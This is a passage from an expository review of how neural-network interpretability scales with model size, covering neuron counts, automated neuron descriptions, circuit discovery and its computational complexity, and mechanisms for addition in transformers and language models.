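The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column gives the average increase in the number of neurons needed each time the number of parameters doubles. This increase is below 100% in every family, so the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Size does not explain all the differences between families, since the Granite model with 2 billion parameters needed more neurons than the OLMo model with 7 billion. The larger of two mixture-of-experts Granite models also needed more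 neurons than the smaller one, mostly because it has more layers.

Earlier research had also found that larger models use their neurons more selectively. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models have more dead neurons, which never activate, and more neurons that detect particular tokens. The rising number of neurons in use suggests that larger models are more complex, although either this selectivity or the falling share in Gemma, taken alone, might suggest that they are simpler.

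However, this number measures how much of a model is active, not how hard the activity is to explain. Twenty times as many neurons might need an explanation twenty times as long if each had a separate job and their effects added up. It would be longer if the neurons depended on each other in complicated ways, and much shorter if many did the same thing.

The 2.9% limit is also stricter for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss. It allows the loss to rise by 0.087 in a model that starts at 3.0, but only by 0.058 in one that starts at 2.0. This difference could explain part of the increase in neurons needed. The test also selects neurons by the strength of their activations, and a better selection method might need fewer.

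A researcher also doesn't have to explain every neuron that a model needs for ordinary text to understand one behaviour. Arora and colleagues reproduced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons, whereas the Granite model of similar size needed 170,000 to keep all its predictions nearly unchanged. The numbers differ mainly because the first covers only one behaviour. The larger number is more relevant to a complete account, and it grows with the model.

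### Automatic descriptions of neurons

An earlier result seemed to show that individual neurons become harder to explain as models grow. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used one language model to describe the neurons of another, as part of the automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI.

The method has three steps. GPT-4 first reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activations, and writes a short description of what activates it. A language model then uses only this description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. Finally, a program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is usually the correlation between them, so 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

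Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university course, also describe a more demanding score. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the average activation)

For example, if replacing the neuron's activations with their average changes the output by 0.010 and replacing them with the predicted activations changes it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because this score takes much more computation.

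OpenAI researchers described all 307,200 neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 of the descriptions (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores also "plummet" as the model under study gets larger.

OpenAI suggested that the two trends might be connected, because a larger model usually has more layers. Suppose neurons in the first six layers score 0.4 on average and those in later layers score 0.1. If every layer has the same number of neurons, a 12-layer model would average 0.25 and a 48-layer model about 0.14. The average would fall even though neurons at the same depth were equally easy to explain in both models.

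Huang, Geiger and colleagues later tested descriptions from this project in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described. A falling score may therefore reflect poor descriptions as much as neurons that are harder to understand.

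How easily a layer can be explained also depends on what is being described. In one layer, Bills and colleagues replaced single neurons with directions, which are combinations of neurons, and adjusted them to be easier to explain. The average explanation score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. The rise is partly due to choosing directions for their scores, but it shows that a layer with poorly explained neurons can contain patterns that are much easier to describe.

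Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods that describe a neuron in one attempt still miss some of the concepts it responds to, and they propose using several AI agents instead. Goodfire's agents, which test their descriptions by experiment, did far better than the 2023 method on a much larger model. Cammarata's audit gave similar results for models of very different sizes. The newer studies use different measures, so they do not show that the old trend has reversed. But the steep fall reported in 2023 is now only weak evidence that neurons in larger models are inherently harder to describe.

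### Image networks of different sizes

People can also judge neurons directly, without descriptions written by a language model. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had people do this for nine image networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million.

One might expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because they have more room to give each feature its own unit and because networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like those of people. To test this, Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They were then asked which of two new images activated the unit more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000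 answers.

When the examples were ordinary photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time and guessed correctly in half of the remaining cases. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million didn't help either.

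This does not necessarily mean that people understood 60% of what the units do, because the new images were usually the most extreme examples available, and accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones. The networks also differed in design, not just size. Cammarata's InceptionV1 networks provide a cleaner comparison because they shared a design but differed in size by a factor of up to 300. But Cammarata judged the neurons personally, while the participants in Zimmermann's study had no stake in the result. Neither study found that units became much harder to understand simply because a network had more of them.

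### The same task in larger models

Studies of single units cannot show whether larger models combine their parts in more complicated ways. Following one task through models of different sizes helps answer that question. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. They looked for network circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training.

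The four tasks were choosing the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and completing a range of years. In the last task, the model had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. By the end of training, all but the weakest model did about equally well on each task. This makes the comparison unusually fair, because the larger models were solving the same problems and did not solve them much better.

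A program first estimated how much each link between attention heads and MLP layers mattered. It then searched for the smallest set of important links that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other links carried activations from an altered sentence. For the sentence about Mary and John, the altered version changed who gave the drink.

Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used a similar procedure to choose the indirect object. In each of them, as in GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads helped name-mover heads find the right name. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, but larger ones did. Heads that lower the score of names already in the text helped the Pythia models, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small reduced the score of the correct name.

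The procedure also stayed much the same during training, even when different heads carried it out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance hardly changed. A description of the procedure can therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of the heads involved.

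The lists did get longer in larger models. The correlation between the size of a model and the number of heads and MLP layers in its network circuit was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations come from only a handful of models and measure how consistently the two sizes rise together, not how steeply, so we cannot use them to calculate how large a circuit would be in a model with a trillion parameters.

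Together, these results help explain why a larger model can seem both as easy to understand as a smaller one and harder. The description "name movers copy the name that appears only once" is equally short whether there are three name movers or thirty. But working out what each head contributes, or predicting what happens when some of them fail, takes more work in the larger model. Similarly, the 6502 is easy to describe as a set of modules and much harder to describe transistor by transistor.

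Tigges, Hanna and colleagues warn that their tasks are simple enough for small models and that all their models come from one family. A task that only large models can do might have many possible solutions, and different models might learn different ones.

### How interactions multiply

The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 14,000 neurons for a token, and these form about 98 million pairs. The largest needs 286,000, which form about 41 billion pairs. That is over 400 times as many pairs for about 20 times as many neurons. Most of these pairs may not interact in any important way, but a researcher does not know in advance which ones do.

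The number of possible groups of parts grows even faster, because each additional part doubles it. The 32 functional cells in Thompson's tone discriminator can form 2³² groups, or about 4.3 billion. Testing them all at a million per second would take 72 minutes. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small can form 2¹⁴⁴ groups, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years.

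A search can be easy even when the number of possibilities is huge. To find the ten heaviest of 144 stones, one can weigh each stone once instead of weighing every group of ten. This works because the weight of a group is the sum of its members' weights. The same method would fail for attention heads that back each other up, because their combined effect is not the sum of their individual effects. Computational complexity theory studies which problems have such shortcuts.

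*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses complexity theory to compare three kinds of system that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and output yes or no. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A decision tree checks one input at a time and follows the branch that matches its value. The third kind is a neural network with at least one layer of ReLU neurons between its inputs and its output.

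| Question about an answer | Perceptron | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Are there k or fewer inputs that guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give yes? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

A question is "easy" if some method can answer it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists for the hard questions, and every known method for answering them can take exponentially long.

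Ranking a perceptron's inputs by importance is enough to find the fewest input changes that reverse its answer. Suppose a perceptron adds 5, 3 and 2 for its three inputs and answers yes if the total is at least 4. When all three inputs are on, the total is 10. Switching off the most important input leaves 5, so the answer is still yes. Switching off the next as well leaves 2, so it takes two changes to reverse the answer. The problem is harder in a network with hidden neurons because the importance of one input can depend on all the others, so no fixed ranking is enough.

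Barceló and colleagues also found that, under standard assumptions and with limits on the precision of the weights, the first question is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This fits ARC's experience that its methods break down as networks get deeper, although ARC was asking a different question.

### How hard it is to find a network circuit

These questions concern a network's inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the neurons inside. One problem is to find, for a network M, an input x and a number u, a set of neurons C such that

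C(x) = M(x) and C contains at most u neurons,

where C(x) is the output with every neuron outside C ablated. This is a simplified version of what researchers do when they look for a small network circuit.

The problem is hard even for one input. It is harder still when C must match the network on every possible input, which may help explain why a network circuit that works on test sentences can fail on new ones. The problem remains hard in shallow networks. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or to check that no small group of removals would change it. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method exists for finding several kinds of approximate answer, such as a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest.

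Some useful problems are easy. Finding neurons that are strongly active for one set of inputs but not another only requires running the network on both sets and recording the activations. It can therefore be easy to find a neuron that responds to Colorado but hard to find the smallest group of neurons that produces a particular answer about Colorado. This difference may partly explain the gap between describing neurons and explaining how they work together.

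It is also easy to find a working circuit in which at least one neuron is essential. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit produces the right output and needs that last neuron, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think some popular programs for finding network circuits succeed because they solve this easier problem, which would also explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary.

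Thompson's clamping search worked in a similar way, so it could not rule out a smaller working set than the 32 cells it found. The tone discriminator was small enough for people to study those cells anyway. In a large model, unnecessary parts can add thousands of connections to the explanation.

### Why trained networks may be easier than the worst case

A proof that a problem is hard means that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve every case, though some cases may still be easy. Barceló and colleagues proved one of their results by turning a hard puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, into a neural network. A fast method for answering their first question about any network would therefore also solve the puzzle. There is no obvious reason why training on text or images would produce networks like these.

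Other problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. For example, existing programs solve many large instances of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate their single-input problem into satisfiability and try these programs on it. This is not possible for the version that covers every input.

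The proofs also don't cover circuits that only approximately reproduce a model's output, which researchers use all the time. Adolfi and colleagues considered circuits slightly larger than the smallest, and methods that occasionally fail, but left this kind of approximation for future work. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects preserved 87% of the score difference, and the target in the Pythia study was at least 80%. Finding such a circuit might be easier than finding one that matches the model exactly, or it might be just as hard.

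Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case, and suggest looking for the properties that determine how difficult a network is in practice. Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing programs often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence is limited, because the programs themselves may be at fault. For example, standard methods missed a simple structure that was certainly present in the 6502 processor.

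At least some trained networks are far from the worst case. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers are highly accurate, without running them on every input.

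## Task complexity: how much there is to explain

The transformers that find the largest of four numbers are easy to check partly because their task follows a simple rule, whereas a complete account of the box with twenty switches has to include its random table. A complete account of any system can't be shorter than the shortest description of what the system does, however well someone understands the parts.

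### The shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea precise. The complexity of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs that string and then stops. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed the theory independently in the 1960s.

The string 01 repeated a million times is two million digits long, but a short program can produce it. The program needs only an instruction to repeat 01 and the number one million, and that number takes 20 bits to write. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives a similar example and notes that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to go around. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits but fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter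 than 90 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in 1,024 of these strings can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The same reasoning applies to a system's behaviour, because its outputs for every possible input, listed in a fixed order, form a string. An account that covers fewer inputs or allows some errors can be shorter.

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a program that generates some data proves that the data's complexity is no greater than the program's length, but a shorter program may exist. The digits of π, for example, look random, although a short program generates them. Similarly, failing to find a short explanation of a network doesn't prove that none exists.

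A short description also may not explain anything. A program that trains a small network on data it generates itself might be 5,000 characters long, or 40,000 bits. If the network has 226,000 parameters of 32 bits each, its weights take up about 7.2 million bits. Running the program again from the same random starting point, with exactly repeatable arithmetic, would reproduce every weight. The program is therefore a complete description of the network and far shorter than the weights, but it does not explain how the network performs its task.

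Researchers also have to decide what to describe concisely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* contrasts methods for finding short descriptions of a network's activations with its own method, which finds short descriptions of the parameters that matter for each input. The ultimate aim is a short description of the computation, and the paper treats the parameters as only a proxy for it.

### Rules and stored facts

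Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a full table takes about 87,000 bits, but the rule fits in one sentence. A table of random answers from 0 to 112 would be the same size, but it would almost certainly have no description much shorter than 87,000 bits.

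Many facts are like the random table. Knowing the capital of France does not help anyone work out the capital of Peru. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many such facts a language model can store by training models on controlled sets of facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, even when they stored each parameter in 8 bits. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. At 8 bits per character and 3,000 characters per page, 14 billion bits would fill about 580,000 pages.

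The amount a model can store per parameter depends on its training and on how researchers measure it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure fell to 1 bit per parameter when models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Morris and colleagues later estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), their study separated memorisation from generalisation. Two newer experiments gave lower figures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 bit, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits for random data. The estimates differ by a factor of up to seven, but in all these studies capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

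If larger models used all this capacity for unrelated facts, a complete account would have to grow at the same rate. But these figures are maximums from experiments designed to fill the models, and they do not measure how much a model trained on ordinary text has memorised.

Stored facts can also make an account long without making it hard to follow. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out that Kolmogorov complexity mixes structure with randomness, and separates them by describing data in two parts:

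total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

Here "model" means any set of regularities, not just a neural network. For a memorised list of capitals, the first part of the account describes how the system looks up a country, and the second part is the list itself. A researcher only has to work out the first part, so a thousand more capitals would make the account longer but no harder to understand, provided that the system looks them all up in the same way.

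### Addition on a clock

One can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the system by comparing how different networks do the same task. Addition is a good choice because researchers have studied it in networks of very different sizes.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 parameters (calculated from its published dimensions). They found that it represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock.

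On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 6, one turns 240 degrees and then another 180. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network doesn't handle angles directly. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using the identities

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

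where w is the angle for one unit. For 8 and 6 on the clock, the first gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. In the clock example, the cosine is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

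With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the numbers on either side of it 0.9985, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps out of 113. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, and the next number scores about −2 because it is far from the correct answer on most circles.

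The evidence for this account is strong. The formula for the scores explains 95% of their variance. Nanda and colleagues approximated 433 of the 512 neurons well using waves of a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the approximations raised the loss by only 3%. Removing everything in the scores except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the neurons to the scores, the network did worse than random guessing.

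"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" describes the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but it does not isolate how the ReLU neurons multiply the cosines and sines. The matrix theory of permutation networks also left the multiplication step unexplained, and later work showed that this omission mattered.

### From a table to a rule

The network had enough parameters to memorise the whole addition table. At 0.78 bits per parameter, it could hold about 176,000 bits, twice as many as the table needs. But Nanda and colleagues trained it on only 30% of the pairs, and memorising those would not help with the rest.

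During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, the clock method gradually formed, but accuracy on new pairs remained low. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking. It depended on weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or a similar constraint. The clock method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty favours it.

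The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, but what the network had learned changed from something like a table to something like a rule. How much there is to explain in a network can therefore change a great deal while its size stays the same.

The rule does not determine the method, either. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks often learn a different method, called the Pizza algorithm. The network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle, instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 6 o'clock, the midpoint is in the direction of 7 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 2 o'clock. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. The network then has to use other circles to get the answer.

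Networks switched sharply between the two methods as Zhong and colleagues varied the number of neurons and the strength of attention. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm working in parallel, and some used more complicated methods. Knowing only the task would not have been enough to predict which method a network would use.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these methods share a common principle, although earlier studies had found different circuits and different numbers of frequencies depending on the network's design and training. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that the same trigonometric identities are used by a model that gives its answers as images, not only by transformers that output numbers.

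### Trigonometry in language models

A network trained only on modular addition can use all its parameters for that task, while a language model learns addition along with many other things. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

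Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number using four circles and a straight line. A full turn corresponds to 2, 5, 10 or 100 on the different circles, and the position on the line shows roughly how large the number is. They call the combination a helix. To add 36 and 47, for example, one can add the fractions of a turn on each circle:

| Full turn | 36 | 47 | Sum | What it shows about the answer |
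|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | Its last digit is 3 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 47/100 | 83/100 | It ends in 83 |

The circle for 100 would be enough if the model could read it precisely. The other circles help because neighbouring numbers are much further apart on them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this representation by running it on a sum and replacing the activations for the first number with the helix for another number. At the most effective layer, this raised GPT-J's score for the sum with the other number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used that number's actual activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

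They then traced the process through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' effect. About 4,600 neurons, or 1% of the total, are enough for the model to complete 80% of the sums it was tested on.

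As with the one-layer transformer, the step that creates the sum remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities, but could not isolate the calculation. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may use additional methods.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already proposed a different account of how language models do arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that these models rely on many neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb, rather than on a single algorithm or a memorised table. The combined effect of these rules usually favours the correct answer.

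One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. It is therefore active for 226 − 68, which is 158. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both. A few more neurons with overlapping effects could single out 158, even though no neuron calculates the answer by itself.

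Nikankin and colleagues found that for each of four operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or about 3,200 in total, were enough for correct answers. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the others. An automatic test matched 91% of the neurons to at least one type of rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in a certain range". The test counted a match if the inputs that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. The researchers defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

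They tested the account by ablating all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several types of rule and the neurons do not always follow their rules. The account explained the model's mistakes less well. Problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, and the neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker.

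### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, and found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, while the other works out its last digit. The second path includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means it must be 95.

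An earlier study by Zhou and colleagues found a similar division of labour in a version of GPT-2 XL trained further on arithmetic. According to *Close enough?* (2026), the MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers use fast waves for properties such as whether it is even.

### Do the accounts conflict?

These accounts are more compatible than their names suggest, because the helix describes how the model represents numbers and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 8 repeats its behaviour every ten numbers, so it can be described as a rule of thumb or as part of a wave with a period of 10. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to a slow wave or to the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations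 of such waves, and this preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the real values.

Researchers still disagree about whether the combination amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a more complicated mechanism. A clean algorithm should work for every pair of numbers, but GPT-J gets almost one sum in five wrong.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports results from a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters that had further training on arithmetic. Simple classifiers could read the last digit of each input number from the activations where the model has to give its answer, but they could barely detect the last digit of the sum. The model had the circles for its inputs but apparently did not combine them into one for the answer. The larger models may do better, so this result does not refute Kantamneni and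 Tegmark, but it shows that circles alone are poor evidence for the clock method.

A model may also have more than one mechanism for a single task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that calling something "the" addition circuit is misleading, because researchers find several interacting mechanisms.

### Did the explanation grow with the model?

| Model | Parameters | Task | Parts in the account | Main gap |
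|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 226,000 | Addition modulo 113 | 433 neurons | How neurons multiply |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Sums of numbers up to 99 | 20 heads and about 4,600 neurons | How layers combine the two numbers |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 | 3,200 neurons per operation | Why some answers are wrong |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Sums such as 36 + 59 | Two paths made of features | Error terms and where attention heads look |

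GPT-J has about 27,000 times as many parameters as the one-layer transformer, but the explanation includes only about eleven times as many neurons. The basic method takes a few sentences to describe in both cases.

This comparison probably understates the growth, because the list of neurons in GPT-J is enough for only 80% of the sums tested, whereas the account of the small network reproduces nearly all of its behaviour. The tasks also differ slightly, and GPT-J has many more layers through which neurons can affect one another.

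A larger model can also need less explanation if it uses one mechanism for several tasks. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out dates. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. It does something similar for days of the week and hours of the day. Someone who had already explained addition would therefore need to explain only the conversions.

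### Simple tasks with complicated solutions

The length of an explanation depends on more than the task. The clock and Pizza algorithms both add accurately, but they are not equally easy to explain. Solutions also vary among networks trained to track parity (whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd or even). *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes 30 such networks, all 100% accurate. By one measure, the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

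ARC's 432-parameter network and the tone discriminator are clearer examples of the problem. Both perform tasks that are easy to describe, but nobody has fully explained how either system works.

The description of the task may also be shorter than the description of what the system does. "Adds two numbers" describes a calculator, but not GPT-J, which gets about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong. If the mistakes followed no pattern, it would take about 7,100 bits to list which sums they were, and more to record the wrong answers. The model makes more mistakes with larger numbers, so the list could be shorter than that. Even so, an imperfect solution to a simple task can take longer to describe fully than a perfect one.

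Task complexity therefore sets a lower limit on the length of an explanation. The explanation can be longer if the search happened to find a needlessly complicated solution. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) changes the solution by training a model further so that a behaviour depends on a more concentrated circuit. The limit matters most for systems that have learned many unrelated things, because no method of analysis can make a complete explanation of them short.

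### Language as many small tasks

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model's abilities consist of many separate pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. According to their hypothesis, a model either has a given piece or does not, and training adds the most frequently used ones first. They suggest that the number of uses falls with rank k in a regular way:

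share of predictions that use piece k ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

If each piece requires the same number of parameters, C, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C pieces. The loss from the missing pieces is then proportional to (N/C)^(−α). This would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if each ability appears suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The ability to do each subtask appeared fairly abruptly at a certain network size, but the average loss fell smoothly as networks grew.

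For language, they grouped 10,000 predictions by a 19-million-parameter model according to how training on each prediction would change the weights. Similar changes suggest that the model uses the same part for both predictions. Many of the groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. When the groups were ranked from largest to smallest, their size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.24. Their theory predicted 1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it precisely.

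The loss of the Pythia models suggests that α is about 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of pieces reduces the remaining loss by less than 6%, and halving that loss takes more than 4,000 times as many pieces. The formula also implies that the thousand most common pieces account for about 46% of predictions, so a researcher who explained all of them perfectly would still be unable to explain most of what the model does. The million most common account for about 70%.

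On this view, understanding a network means listing its pieces. A model ten times as large would have a list ten times as long, but each entry could be just as easy to explain. This would fit the evidence that researchers can explain particular mechanisms in very large models but have no complete account of any such model.

However, the assumption of separate pieces is doubtful. Michaud and colleagues found that most predictions improve at several model sizes, which suggests that each depends on more than one piece. They also note that pieces may build on one another, though their model treats them as independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from more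 basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

Larger models may also share pieces between tasks more often, so the list of things to explain would grow more slowly. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for the idea of "opposite" in English, French and Chinese, and that larger models share more circuitry between languages.

It is also unclear what counts as one piece. Addition could be a single piece, described by the helix, or thousands of pieces, one for each neuron's rule of thumb. The shorter description is easier to understand, but it doesn't show which sums the model will get wrong.

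## What this implies for interpreting larger models

The possible causes of difficulty predict different kinds of work as models grow, and so favour different research strategies.

### What each cause predicts

Suppose difficulty depends only on the number of parts, and anyone can describe one part without studying the rest. A model with ten times as many neurons then needs ten times as many descriptions. This work is easy to divide because people or programs can describe the neurons in any order and test each description separately. Cheaper labour reduces the cost in direct proportion.

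If the difficulty of understanding a model depends on how its parts interact, describing every part is only the first step, as it was for the permutation networks. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) found that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether activating it will change the model's behaviour. A label based only on the text that activates the feature omits those connections. The work is also harder to divide, because whoever explains one part needs to know what others have learned about the parts around it.

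If the difficulty of understanding a model depends on the task, a complete account of the model has to get longer as the model learns more, even if its neurons are easy to interpret and it has few connections. Such an account could still be useful, like an encyclopedia, because people can look up one entry without reading the others.

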